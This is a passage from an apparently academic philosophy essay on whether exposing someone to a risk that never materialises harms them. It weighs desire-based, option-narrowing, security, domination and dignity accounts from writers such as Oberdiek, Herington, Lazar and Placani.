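We could also describe the preference more narrowly, for instance as one against an increased risk of dying in a defective plane, imposed without consent. The drive to the shops would not frustrate this preference. But few people have preferences that detailed, and Maheshwari points out that the size of the risk depends on the group in which we count the deaths, so the same flight could frustrate a preference on one description and not on another.

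### Zhou's defence and what survives

Zhou nonetheless defended a desire-based account in 2024. He claims that people exposed to *unwanted* risks can suffer harm, which avoids Perry's objection because the claim doesn't cover someone who welcomes a risk. He considers the strongest objection to be that risk-harm doesn't exist, and he answers it separately from objections that accepting risk-harm has awkward consequences. This separation is sensible, because such consequences wouldn't show that risk-harm doesn't exist. The complaint about everyday acts, for example, is that drivers would turn out to harm pedestrians they never touch, which might be inconvenient but could still be true.

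Zhou's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), sets out a fuller version. It adopts the historical test of harm, on which being harmed means being made worse off than before. It treats a risk as the probability that something will happen, and argues that on a desire-based account unwanted exposure is enough for harm. The historical test makes little difference for Bill's passengers, who were safer in the departure lounge, but it could matter a great deal for Bao. If her heart was dangerous from birth, she was never safer than she was at thirty, so it is hard to see how the defect could have left her worse off than before. Someone who developed the same defect at twenty would have suffered a harm. This difference is uncomfortable because both people face the same danger and equally want to be rid of it.

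This kind of account supports a modest version of the Risk Harm Thesis. If desire theories of welfare are right, and desires can count even when we never learn whether they were satisfied, then exposure to risk harms anyone who wants safety for its own sake, and one such person is enough to make the thesis true. But for most people, who want to be safe because they want to stay alive and well, Bowen's objection still seems correct. A desire theorist can avoid the objection by counting derivative desires, but must then accept that you are better off needing the ladder.

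Many people may have a non-derivative wish that no one gamble with their lives for fun, which is close to a wish for safety but not the same. They would hate to learn that someone had done this, even after finding out that the chamber was empty. On a desire theory, the shooter frustrates that wish and so harms the sleeper. But such people don't mind the odds themselves if news of a past heart defect with the same odds would only relieve them. If they mind the gamble because they think it wrong to treat them that way, then the harm depends on the wrong. Bowen makes the corresponding point about risk in general, arguing that if we want not to be at risk because we think risk matters morally, that desire can't be why risk matters.

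## Risk as a narrowing of a person's options

An account based on preferences has trouble explaining how risk harms people who have no view about the danger they are in, or who want safety only as a means to staying alive. John Oberdiek bases his account on people's options instead. He thinks that exposing someone to a risk makes some of her options unsafe, which leaves her with fewer good ways to live, and that this can happen whether or not she knows or minds.

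In a 2009 article, "Towards a Right Against Risking", Oberdiek first set out the idea that being exposed to risk narrows a person's options. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, asked why exposing people to risk needs a justification at all, whereas lawyers and philosophers usually ask what makes a risk unjustified. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, gave that question a chapter, followed by chapters on a right against risking and on which risks are justifiable.

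### From a hidden trap to a foreclosed option

The account relies on the theory of autonomy in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thought that autonomous people shape their own lives, which requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of valuable options. He illustrated the last condition with two examples. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive, but he never decides anything more important than whether to eat now or later. A woman on a desert island has to devote all her energy to escaping a fierce animal that hunts her. Neither leads an autonomous life, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all desperate. Raz considered the variety of a person's options more important than their number.

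Suppose someone hides a trap on a path. People can still physically step there, but the trap gives them a decisive reason not to, even if they don't know about that reason. In a passage that Bowen quotes, Oberdiek writes that the trap takes the option away, "or more accurately renders unacceptable the exercise of the option". This is what he means by saying that a risk "normatively forecloses" an option.

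Oberdiek thinks other risks work the same way. A drunk driver speeding down a street makes it unsafe to step off the kerb, even for a pedestrian who hasn't seen him. Losing that worthwhile option narrows her range of options and so makes her less autonomous. The loss doesn't affect her body or her experiences, and Oberdiek locates it in what he calls her "normative life". If someone laid enough traps around her, she would have no autonomy left.

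Oberdiek doesn't claim that every risk has this effect. In a note to the 2012 article, he concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from him in his working life in the city. He also thinks that a risk can reduce someone's autonomy even if she still has options besides the one she takes. The hard cases are in between, and he refers readers to the 2009 article for a way to sort them.

Bowen reports a related objection from the philosopher Ben Colburn. Someone who loses one option may still have an adequate range of options, so Raz's condition is satisfied and the risk did her no harm. Bowen suggests that a defender could revise the condition so that any loss of options reduces autonomy somewhat. This revision seems sensible, but it implies that most brief risks reduce a person's autonomy very slightly.

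### Harm, setback or wrong

Oberdiek's critics disagree about whether he is claiming that the risk harms the pedestrian. Rowe and Bowen think he is. Anthony Sebok, in a 2013 review of the 2012 article for the online law journal Jotwell, reads him as explaining why imposing a risk is prima facie wrong even if it causes no harm, or at least no harm that the law would normally recognise.

Oberdiek's words mostly settle whether this narrowing of options is a harm. He denies that pure risks involve *material* harm, such as injury or fear, but he says that they can set back a "nonmaterial autonomy interest" and, in the note about the forest, that they "can constitute nonmaterial harm". These two phrases describe the same thing on Feinberg's account of harm, which Oberdiek adopts, because a setback to a legitimate interest *is* a harm. Whether the exposure also wrongs the pedestrian depends on whether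 the driver can justify it. An ambulance driver who speeds past her on the way to an emergency may narrow her options just as much without wronging her.

He also says, in a passage quoted by Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, that people who impose risks claim authority over other people's lives. Claiming such authority would be objectionable even if the victim kept all her options, so it can't support the claim that losing options is a harm. Rowe and Bowen are therefore right to assess the argument about options separately, as a theory of harm.

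### Whether the options really disappear

Sebok thinks that Oberdiek speaks "metaphorically twice over" when he says that risk limits people's options. He imagines that while you eat dinner, unaware of him, he points a revolver at you with one bullet in its six chambers. He pulls the trigger, and the gun doesn't fire.

Sebok's first objection is that pointing a gun at you while you eat dinner leaves you able to do everything you could do before, and only makes a bad result more likely. Oberdiek can reply by describing the options more precisely. Eating dinner in safety is a different option from eating it at gunpoint, much as a paid job is a different option from the same job without pay, and the gunman takes away the safe dinner. But if we describe options this finely, every risk removes one by definition, because you can no longer do the same thing without the risk. That leaves the original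 question of whether losing that option is bad for you when you come to no harm.

Sebok also objects, less convincingly, that your autonomy seems unaffected once the danger has passed, because your options are back to what they were. Kenneth Simons, who reviewed Oberdiek's book for Jotwell in 2018, supports Oberdiek here with an example from John Locke. A man wakes up in a room that, unknown to him, is locked. He enjoys talking to the person he finds there and doesn't try to leave. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily but is "not at liberty not to stay". If someone unlocked the door before he tried to leave, he would still have been unable to leave until then.

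However, the man in the locked room would have failed if he had tried the door, whereas you ate your dinner and nothing stopped you. Or suppose a faulty trap closes on one walker in six, and you walk over it without setting it off. The path was a bad choice beforehand, but it is hard to believe you lacked the option of walking down it unharmed when you did so. Sebok's objection is therefore strongest when the danger comes with what the victim actually does, as in Russian roulette.

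Oberdiek could insist that we must judge beforehand whether an option is acceptable, given the odds. But he measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and Rowe doubts that a risk of this kind could take away anyone's options. If a shooter has every reason to think her gun is loaded but it holds a blank, the park bench where her target sits is perfectly safe. Rowe considers the reply that a non-material interest can suffer a setback without anything touching it. He answers that a trap still makes an option defective in a way that the shooter's belief cannot.

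This argument may be a little hasty, because evidence can affect what people ought to do. A walker who sees warning signs should avoid a path even if someone put them up as a joke. But if the joker removes the signs before anyone comes along, it would be odd to say that he deprived the village of its path for the few minutes they were up.

### Two Doors and the sleeper

Bowen tests the account with a case called Two Doors. Chooser has to pick between two doors, A and B, which stand for two valuable things she could do. Locker locks door B, but Chooser picks door A and never finds out. If autonomy requires an adequate range of options, and autonomy is part of wellbeing, Locker has harmed her.

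Many people will accept that verdict, but it may have little to do with risk. Locker puts at risk only Chooser's chance of getting what she wants, and the size of that risk depends on how likely she is to try door B. Suppose that door B leads to a play and that she was almost certain to prefer the concert behind door A. The risk to her is then tiny, but door B is just as locked as it would be if she had been undecided. If she has lost something, it is the use of door B, and that loss is certain. Oberdiek's forest trap suggests that he would give less weight to options that play no part in a person's life. But an option can matter to someone who is unlikely to use it, as the freedom to leave her church may matter a great deal to a devout woman who never will.

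It is harder to say what option the shooter takes from the sleeper. Bowen's second version of the case is meant to rule out the natural answer, that the shooter threatens all the sleeper's future options because death would end them. In this version, Chooser faces a second choice, between A1 and A2 if she goes through door A, or between B1 and B2 if she goes through door B. Locker locks door B as before, and Chooser goes through door A. Her first choice was not autonomous, because she had only one real option, but her choice between A1 and A2 is. Otherwise a single choice without enough options would make every later choice non-autonomous too, which is implausible. Similarly, the sleeper wakes up with all the choices she would have had anyway, because the shooter only risked taking them away.

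A better answer is that the shooter took away the sleeper's option of sleeping safely in her own bed. Bowen allows that the shooter might have kept the sleeper's choice to go to sleep from being autonomous. Oberdiek counts ways of being, as well as things to do, among a person's options, borrowing the phrase "doings and beings" from the economist Amartya Sen. Resting safely at home is a very valuable way of being, and people can have it while unconscious.

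But this makes the harm look far too small. Suppose a hotel guest's door jams for a few minutes while she is asleep. She briefly couldn't leave her room, but hardly anyone would think this mattered. The sleeper in the roulette case also lost one option for a moment, and she too had no plans to do anything else. If the shooter did something much worse to her, it is surely because she might have died.

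Oberdiek can try to account for the fact that some risks are worse than others. He writes that risks attach "sanctions" to options, and a sanction can be light or heavy. The threat of death is a heavier sanction than the threat of a paintball, so roulette with a real gun more completely forecloses the option of using the bed. This ranks the cases correctly. But if we measure the loss of an option by the severity and likelihood of the threatened injury, we could have ranked the cases by those two factors alone, without mentioning options.

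Simons gives two examples that separate the two measures. In one, someone fires a gun that will kill you only if you sit perfectly still in your chair, and in the other, someone builds a contraption that will kill you if you move at all. The gun forecloses one option and the contraption forecloses every other option, so on Oberdiek's view the contraption should be much worse. But if you were going to sit still anyway, the gun is much more likely to kill you, and Simons thinks it interferes with your rights more seriously. That seems right. Being unable to move for an hour is a serious loss of freedom that you could reasonably resent, but loss of freedom isn't what makes the gun so bad.

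### Infants and others who cannot choose

Bowen also objects that only people who are capable of autonomy can lose it. Killing a baby is terrible, but it doesn't frustrate her autonomy, because she has none yet. It is then hard to see how merely exposing her to a risk of death could do so. The same goes for people with severe mental disabilities.

Oberdiek describes exposure to risk as narrowing someone's "open future", and he cites Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". Feinberg argued that children have rights to options they will be able to use only as adults, and that other people can violate these rights long before then. Sterilising a baby girl, for instance, takes away her choice about having children, even though she won't face it for decades. On this view, killing a baby deprives her of the autonomy she would have had.

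This reply works for dangers that persist. Someone who buries mines where a newborn will one day want to walk has already narrowed the child's future. But the reply doesn't help with a pure risk that is over in a second. Bowen points out that a baby who survives the villain's attempt still has the opportunity to lead an autonomous life, so her future is as open as before. An appeal to the future also can't cover someone in the last stages of dementia, who will not regain the ability to direct her own life.

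### Whether autonomy depends on how people choose

Some philosophers think autonomy depends less on what someone could have chosen than on how she came to choose. Bowen draws such a view from the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone made it *because* she had no acceptable alternative. An autonomous choice must also fit the person's considered view about which of her desires to act on. Chooser's decision in Two Doors meets both conditions. She thought both doors were open and went through door A because she liked what was behind it. The lock on door B didn't affect her decision, so it didn't make her less autonomous.

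Bowen notes that Frankfurt cases also challenge Raz's condition. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who secretly stands ready to make a man choose a certain act if the man shows signs of choosing anything else. The man chooses the act for his own reasons, so nobody intervenes. The decision seems entirely his own, even though he had no alternative.

These examples show that a person can make a choice her own without having other options, but not that having other options is worthless. Locke's man stays in the room for his own reasons, yet he would still be better placed if he could leave. A follower of Raz can say that Olsaretti is right about individual choices, but that Raz was asking what it takes to lead an autonomous *life*. The passage Maheshwari and Nyholm quote from Raz is about a whole life, in which people use their faculties to decide how to live.

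This is a good defence of Raz, but it makes Oberdiek's position harder to sustain. Someone with a job, friends and a city to live in has a huge variety of options over her lifetime, and closing one of them for a few seconds doesn't affect whether she is the author of her life. The woman on Raz's island, however, was in constant danger and knew it. If the animal had stalked her for years without her noticing, she would have been in more danger, since she would have taken no precautions, but she could have spent those years building a house and learning to fish. Raz's example shows what people lose when they have to organise their lives around a danger, which the victim of a pure risk doesn't do.

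### Ferretti on freedom

In *Risk imposition and freedom*, Ferretti (2016) agrees that risks reduce people's opportunities, but she thinks the loss is of overall freedom. She defines freedom empirically, as the range of actions that nothing prevents a person from performing. Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer developed this type of view, on which a person's freedom depends on which bodily movements she is physically able to make (Garnett 2022, *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*).

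Ferretti's version avoids several of the objections to Oberdiek's. She doesn't need to decide when a range of options is adequate, and Olsaretti's view doesn't undermine hers, because freedom of this kind doesn't depend on how people make decisions. It may even extend to infants, since tying a baby down restricts its freedom. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, she thinks that respecting people as moral agents means leaving them a certain measure of overall freedom. So someone could accept her account of what is wrong with imposing risks without believing that those risks make anyone's life go worse.

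The view that risk narrows a person's options faces a difficulty, because dangers usually don't prevent movement. You can walk onto a landmine, but you can't then continue to the next village. Ferretti therefore looks at *compossible* options, meaning those that a person can exercise together. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either one, but not both. The mine likewise removes every combination of crossing the field and doing something afterwards.

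You can be less free even though you stayed on the road. Carter and Shnayderman point out that liberals already count many interferences that never happen, because they ask what would stop a person if she acted in various ways. A locked door makes you unfree to leave even if you never try the handle. Awkwardly, though, this test implies that the sleeper in the roulette case lost no freedom if the chamber under the hammer was empty. Nothing she could have done that night would have led to her being shot, so she could do everything she could have done if the shooter had stayed away.

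We could say instead that a one-in-six chance of death removes a sixth of her freedom, because death would have removed all of it. Her freedom would then fall as the risk rose, as it should. But this sixth is only her expected loss before the trigger was pulled, so someone who thinks that only the outcome matters can accept the figure without agreeing that she actually lost anything.

### Dangers that depend on what the victim does

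Oberdiek's account works best when the danger depends on what the victim chooses. If someone secretly mines a field, the villagers can no longer cross it safely, and it makes sense to say that they have lost the use of the field even if they all keep to the road. Natural causes can also narrow a person's options. Stefánsson's woman with the undetected heart condition can't safely take up some demanding jobs and sports, because enough stress could kill her.

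The image of a trap can mislead us because, as Simons notes, much of its force comes from the trapper's bad intentions. He compares a man who deliberately lays a trap that has a 10% chance of catching you with one who, not knowing you are there, carelessly digs a ditch all the way round you, which you have an 80% chance of falling into. The careless man restricts your options far more, although only the trapper meant to confine you.

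If a speeding driver weaves through the traffic beside you, a small turn of your steering wheel could kill you, so you have lost some freedom to move. But the driver might also hit you while you stay in your lane. Loss of options explains the harm in the first danger much better than in the second.

The account fits worst when the victim's choices make no difference to the risk. In one of Simons's medical examples, negligent surgery leaves a patient at much greater risk of a sudden heart attack. He can no longer exercise hard, smoke or overeat as safely as before, so his options are narrower. But Simons doubts that the narrower options are what would upset him if he learned about the risk on his deathbed. In a more extreme example, a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient that could cause fatal bleeding at any time. Nothing the patient does makes the bleeding more or less likely, but he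 would presumably be just as upset as the heart patient.

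## Security as a good that exposure takes away

The patient with the sponge inside him can do everything he could do before the operation, but he is not safe. Some philosophers think being safe is part of living well, even when none of a person's choices depends on it. If they are right, a risk can harm someone just by making them less safe.

Herington defines a person's security in some good, such as her health or income, as the probability that she will enjoy at least that much of it. He distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. Fact-relative, or objective, security is the objective probability given the state of the world at the time. Belief-relative security is the probability she would assign. The affect of security is a feeling of calm, which doesn't always match her beliefs. Someone with an anxiety disorder may believe she is safe and still feel terrible, while an undocumented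 migrant on anti-anxiety medication may feel calm about a home he knows he could lose. A pure risk can take away only objective security, because its victim neither believes nor feels that anything is wrong.

Objective security also differs from escaping injury. Herington describes a fourth woman, Dina, who believes she has Ava's heart defect despite plenty of evidence that she doesn't.

| | Her heart | What she believes about it | Is she safe? | Does she feel safe? |
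|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | Has a 30% chance of killing her each year | It could kill her | No | No |
| Bao | Has a 30% chance of killing her each year | It is healthy | No | Yes |
| Carol | Healthy | It is healthy | Yes | Yes |
| Dina | Healthy | It could kill her | Yes | No |

None of the four women's hearts ever fails, including those of the two who were at risk. If objective security is part of wellbeing, then Bao's life went worse than Carol's in at least one respect.

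### Depending on luck

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, uses a narrower idea of security, the robust avoidance of *wrongful* harm. A person has it only if they actually avoid wrongful harm, and not by luck. The idea comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued that we enjoy some goods only if we would keep a simpler good in a range of other circumstances. Friendship, for instance, requires that your friend would still support you if you lost your money or your looks.

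Lazar's main claim is that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely their death was beforehand. In Lazar's example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the building has passed its checks, and she puts the chance that anyone is inside at 1%. In another, she hears a voice that could be a television but probably isn't, and she puts the chance at 80%. Bruce dies either way, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more gravely in the second version, partly because she made him less secure. By going ahead at 80%, she shows that she would also have gone ahead at any lower figure, so Bruce would have needed much more luck to be safe from her. If Charlie had been exposed to the same risk and survived, Allie would have made him less secure too.

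Charlie's position is close to the sleeper's, so Lazar's reasons for thinking Charlie is worse off are relevant to the sleeper too. Security brings peace of mind and lets people plan, but Lazar thinks it would be valuable without those benefits. One reason he gives is that people who depend on luck have less control over their lives, and so are less autonomous.

This seems to confuse safety with control. Daemen (2022), in *Being Sure and Living Well*, points out that we can be sure of good weather at the weekend without having any control over it. People can also have control without safety. A climber on a difficult rock face is in more danger than an airline passenger, but she has far more control over whether she survives. The sleeper had no control over anything that night, whether or not the shooter came in. Bowen thinks this part of Lazar's view faces the same objections as the account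 on which risks narrow our options. The two are not quite alike, since control over whether you survive is different from having a range of options. But a baby has neither, so his objection about infants still applies.

Lazar's other reason concerns the people around us. We are safe largely because they are reliably disposed not to threaten us, to protect us from threats and to compensate us if that protection fails. He thinks this care itself makes us better off, even if we never need their help. Bowen's doubts about whether other people's attitudes affect our wellbeing apply here too, and he adds that this reason covers only risks from other people. A rotten branch over someone's bed may be as dangerous as a revolver, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped caring about her. Lazar can accept this, because he defined security in terms of wrongful harm. But he would then have to agree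 that Bao's heart defect takes away no security in his sense, and that being in danger isn't enough to make someone worse off.

It is also unclear that the *exposure* takes this good away. If the sleeper benefits from her housemate's concern, she lost that benefit when the housemate stopped caring whether she lived, perhaps weeks before picking up the revolver. An equally indifferent housemate who never got a gun would have deprived her of just as much. Lazar discusses a similar case, in which Allie acts despite a 1% risk to Bruce but would have gone ahead at 80%. He is open to the view that Bruce's security depends on her disposition, but he would limit Bruce's complaint to what she committed herself to by acting. That limit is sensible for judging Allie's act, but if Bruce's wellbeing depends on her disposition towards him, it is hard to see why it should fall only by the amount that her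 act reveals.

### Making plans

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, asked whether being at risk of not meeting your physical needs in the future makes you worse off now. On Herington's reconstruction, he argued that it does because it prevents you from making reasonable plans:

1. Someone who can't make reasonable plans is worse off for it.
2. A plan is reasonable only if the beliefs it takes for granted are likely to be true.
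3. Every plan takes for granted that the planner will be alive and well enough to carry it out.
4. Someone whose vital needs are at grave risk can't reasonably take this for granted, so she is worse off.

Bao's chance of surviving even two years is 49%. By this argument, she can't reasonably plan a three-year degree, although she doesn't know that anything is stopping her.

Herington replies that the planner's beliefs are what matter for planning. He asks us to imagine that Ava and Dina, who both expect to die soon, make only short and sketchy plans and achieve very little. John's view implies that Dina is better off, because her heart is healthy and long-term plans would be reasonable for her. But while she expects to die soon, she is no more able than Ava to make such plans, and it doesn't help her that she would be right to make them if she changed her mind.

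Bao also doesn't seem to lose anything that makes planning valuable in itself. Herington considers three accounts of that value. Planning might teach us what kind of agents we are. It might be part of achieving things, since building a million-dollar business is an achievement and inheriting a million dollars isn't. Or it might connect the earlier and later parts of a life, so that we govern ourselves over time. On all three accounts, the planner needs plans that fit together and include the means to her ends, and Bao can make such plans as easily as Carol. Reasonable plans are more likely to succeed, but Bao's heart didn't cause her plans for those ten years to fail.

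Some kinds of luck make an achievement worth less, and a defender of John might say this of anything Bao achieved, since it was partly luck. A novelist deserves less credit if her publisher muddled two manuscripts and printed a better ending than hers. But if she wrote the whole book herself in a house with an unexploded bomb under the floor, she was lucky in the way Bao was, and the bomb doesn't seem to make the novel any less of an achievement.

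Daemen thinks that Herington himself asks too much of planners, because plans can be conditional. Someone can plan to start a family *if* she finds a caring partner, without believing that she will. She only has to avoid believing that she won't. Ava can make long-term plans as long as she isn't convinced that she will die first. Daemen is right about what planning requires, but planning for two very different futures takes effort that Carol can spend on other things. Daemen's point also weakens John's argument, because people who know about a grave risk can still plan.

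### Insecure work

Most people would say that a worker on a temporary contract is worse off than a colleague with a permanent one, even while both have jobs. Daemen opens with this comparison, and the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit built a theory of disadvantage around this sort of insecurity. Their book *Disadvantage* (2007) concerns "functionings", the things a person manages to do or be, such as having work or staying healthy. In a passage quoted by the Fairness Foundation, they say that one central way to be disadvantaged is to have functionings that "are or become insecure involuntarily". Another is having to risk some functionings to secure others when other people don't have to. They conclude that people need a genuine opportunity for *secure* functioning.

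The temporary worker may put off having a child, save money she would rather spend, or keep quiet about unpaid overtime. Daemen reports a similar example from the book, in which someone afraid of being attacked in the street either pays for taxis everywhere or stays at home. Both people lose something even if the contract is renewed every year and the attack never happens.

But they lose it because somebody knows about the risk. That person needn't be the worker, since a bank may read her contract, notice a risk she missed, and refuse her a mortgage. Suppose a woman with a permanent job works for a firm that comes within a day of bankruptcy. A buyer saves the firm, the directors never disclose how close it came to failing, and she retires from it twenty years later. In a later reply to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Wolff and de-Shalit explain that people care about being able to sustain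 their functionings over time and about being free from worry. This woman sustained hers and never worried. But her job was insecure that week through no choice of her own, so their theory still seems to count her as disadvantaged.

That claim is reasonable in a theory of disadvantage. A government deciding whom to help has to act before it knows which firms will find a buyer, and Herington agrees that security matters for judgements made in advance. Whether the woman's week went worse for her is a separate question, and it's hard to name anything that was worse about it.

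### Two lives with the same events

In a passage that Daemen quotes, John Stuart Mill called security "the most vital of all interests" because nothing could be worth much to us beyond the present moment if someone stronger could take it away in the next. This argument makes security enormously important as protection for other goods. To find out whether security is also valuable in itself, we have to compare lives in which the protection made no difference, such as Bao's and Carol's.

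Many people would still choose Carol's life, but Herington points out that Bao's has much lower *expected* wellbeing, which is reason enough to avoid it in advance. The question is which life was better, looking back after both have ended.

Suppose Carol had a painful back for one of the ten years, and the two lives were otherwise the same in every event and experience. Anyone choosing in advance should still take Carol's life without hesitation, because a year of back pain is minor compared with a 97% chance of dying. But in retrospect Bao seems to have had the better life, since she had the same ten years without the pain. If safety were a large part of wellbeing, Bao's ten years of extreme danger ought to outweigh Carol's back pain.

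Someone who values safety for its own sake could reply that it matters less than avoiding a year of back pain but still matters. This is hard to refute. However, the sleeper faced a one-in-six risk for about a second. If Bao's ten years of danger matter less than a year of back pain, that second can hardly have mattered, and it can't explain why the shooter's act was so serious.

Pettit's example of friendship supports the defender more. A friend who would desert you if you became poor is a worse friend now, even if you stay rich, so some goods depend on what would have happened. But Herington doubts that safety in general is one of them. Friendship depends on what your friend would do in other circumstances, however unlikely those circumstances are. If your wealth is very secure, so is the care of a friend who only likes you for it, but that doesn't make the friendship real. Also, someone's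 love for you has to withstand changes in how she is disposed towards you, but not every accident that could befall either of you. A husband with an undiagnosed heart defect doesn't love his wife any less because he might die suddenly.

### Whether safety can be part of wellbeing

Bowen agrees with Lazar that it matters whether people could easily have come to harm, but he denies that safety is part of wellbeing. He suspects that the idea is circular. If the good is that a person's wellbeing is safe, it can't also be part of her wellbeing, because its definition would then have to mention it.

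If we count security as part of wellbeing, we can probably avoid implying that a person suffers a further loss just because she is at risk of being put at risk. We could list the ordinary parts of wellbeing, such as health and friendship, and then add the security of each, but not the security of that security. Herington's definition already works this way, since it always concerns the security of some particular good.

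Bowen's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, another faces a 25% chance of the same shock, and both are shocked. If losing security is a harm, and a greater harm when the risk is higher, then the first person has suffered more harm overall. Bowen finds this implausible, especially if the example involves lightning instead of an electric shock.

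Lazar can answer the point about lightning, which can't reduce security as he defines it because it isn't a wrongful harm. When people impose the risks, he accepts much of what Bowen finds implausible, because he holds that Allie damages Bruce's security as well as killing him. But Bowen can agree that the first victim has suffered a graver *wrong*, which seems the better description. If the two victims had identical burns, one might have more reason to be angry with the electrician, but a doctor would be right to say that they were equally badly hurt.

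Bowen would therefore use safety to explain people's rights. He borrows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's comparison between a ball at the bottom of a hole and one balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither ball falls, but a slight breeze would have moved the second. Bowen proposes that you can have a right against someone's action only if the action would leave you worse off in at least one situation close to the actual one, and by enough to justify placing that person under a duty. The sleeper meets this condition because she would have died if the cylinder had stopped in a slightly different place. A baby would meet it too. The victim may meet it even in the version with one bullet among a hundred thousand revolvers, since the shooter could have killed her just by reaching for a different gun.

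## Exposure as domination or disrespect

The sleeper has someone to resent, whereas a person lying under a rotten branch does not. Several philosophers therefore base the complaint on the relation between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it. On one account, the shooter has a kind of power over the sleeper that nobody should have. On others, the shooter insults her or acts as though she had no claim to a justification.

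### The kindly master

The idea about power comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit is its most influential recent defender. Republicans ask us to imagine an enslaved man whose master is kind and lets him do whatever he likes. Pettit thinks this man is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. On his view, freedom therefore requires more than the absence of interference. The master *dominates* the man, which means that he has a power to interfere in the man's life that nobody suitably controls, whether or not he uses it.

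Maheshwari and Nyholm take two tests for this sort of power from Pettit. The master can interfere at will, and he can do so with impunity because he faces no penalty and answers to nobody. A judge may do far worse to a defendant than a kind master does to a slave, but the law limits when she can do it, and a higher court can overrule her. If the legal system works as it should, she has power over the defendant without dominating him.

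### Risks that dominate

Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this idea to two cases from the *New York Times*. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his father said he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". In March 2020, office cleaners in San Francisco complained that their employers had sent them, without warning, into rooms where people with the coronavirus had been working. A cleaner at Citigroup in a similar position said she would have stayed at home if she had known. Neither she nor the boy came to any physical harm. (These are pure risks only on the looser definition.)

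They think these people were objecting not only to the odds but also to having no say in what risks they would run. On this account, imposing a risk dominates a person when it puts her safety at someone else's mercy, or when it is itself a use of arbitrary power over what she can safely do. How easily she can get away also matters. A swimmer depends on a coach who exposes her to some danger, but she can find another coach, whereas the cleaner might have lost her job. The power can be mutual and brief. On this view, two drunk drivers who speed past each other dominate each other, even if they never meet again.

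The remedy is to place checks on whoever imposes the risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving the people at risk a part in the decision and a way to contest it, and having institutions hold the imposer to account. Money wouldn't be enough, because a company that paid every household in Chandler could still decide alone where to send its cars. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in states such as California, and that nothing required the companies to consult residents.

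Suppose, though, that Chandler had set up a residents' panel with the power to stop the tests, and the panel had let them go ahead. The boy's family would have lost most of their complaint about domination, but the same cars would have driven down the same streets with the same chance of hitting him. The kindly master is the opposite case, since republicans think he dominates the enslaved man even if the chance that he will ever interfere is negligible. If domination doesn't vary with the probability of injury, it is hard to see how the harm of domination could consist in being exposed to that probability.

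Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the related worry that the cleaner's employers already dominated her and the risk was only a symptom. They reply that domination comes in degrees and can cover some areas of a person's life but not others. An employer who already controls a cleaner's hours may extend that control to her health by sending her into infected rooms. But if her employers could have done this all along, sending her in seems to reveal their power over her more than create it, and Pettit objects to the kindly master's power even when it goes unused.

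They also leave unclear whether domination harms people or wrongs them. They call it both a "moral harm" and an injustice, and they group their account with theories on which imposing a risk can mistreat people beyond its effect on their welfare. Most of the bad effects they describe occur only if the victim knows about the danger. An enslaved man studies his master's moods and tries to please him, and people who feel at someone's mercy become anxious or take burdensome precautions. The sleeper does none of this. The most consistent reading, which also fits Maheshwari's own view of harm, is that domination wrongs the sleeper and harms only people who find out about it.

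Someone could still insist that freedom from domination is part of a good life, whether or not we notice it. That is plausible for the enslaved man, whose whole life depends on his master's goodwill. It is less plausible that a few seconds of domination, which changed nothing else, made the sleeper's life worse.

### Placani on dignity

Placani claims that exposure to risk can harm its victim, but she defends this only for a small class of cases, in which the imposer acts intentionally, without the victim's consent, and is trying to bring about the risked harm. In one of her examples, Martin puts obstacles on the course of a drag race because he thinks danger will make it more fun, although he would be devastated if anyone got hurt. He wants the risk but not the injury, so she sets cases like his aside. She allows that reckless and negligent risks may harm people in the same way, but she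 doesn't try to say which.

In one such case, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, but a car blocks her view. Placani thinks the mother is already worse off. She starts from Feinberg's account of harm and argues that people have an interest in dignity, or roughly, in being treated as moral equals. She counts this as a welfare interest because people need it for almost any plan of life. A person's relationship to the world is as much a part of her life as her body or her wealth, and someone who makes her a target denies her equal place in that world. On this view, the daughter sets back her mother's interest before anyone knows whether the shot will hit.

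This account works well for victims who can't make choices. Placani imagines someone firing at a person in a coma. The victim has no safe movements to lose, but the shooter still treats them as a mere target. Perry argues that only setbacks to core interests harm us, and that our interest in not being at risk derives from our core interest in not being injured. In reply, Placani points out that Perry himself lists dignity as a core interest.

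The difficult part of the argument is showing that an insult makes its target worse off. Placani rejects the idea that dignity cannot be lost, because it would then be hard to see why it needs protecting. But we might protect people from disrespect simply because they are entitled to respect. Public insults can lower someone's standing. If a town makes some residents sit at the back of the bus, their neighbours may learn to look down on them. But nobody saw the daughter's attempt, so everyone else thinks as well of the mother as before. She also has all the same moral claims on her daughter.

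Placani takes another argument from Feinberg, who thought that nearly every wrong sets back some interest of the victim. If someone breaks a promise to you and you happen to benefit, you have still lost some control over your own future. If this is right, whoever wrongs the sleeper almost always harms her too. But Rowe replies that this would show only that wrongful *behaviour* can harm people, not that the risk involved in it can.

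### Kumar on the standing to receive a justification

Rowe takes the contractualist account of wronging from Rahul Kumar's article. "Risking and Wronging" (2015) bases wronging on each person's standing to receive a justification. Maheshwari and Nyholm quote an earlier chapter in which Kumar applies this idea to a drunk driver, who wrongs a pedestrian because he has, without justification, "taken your life in his hands". She is entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk to her within acceptable limits, and he culpably fails to do so.

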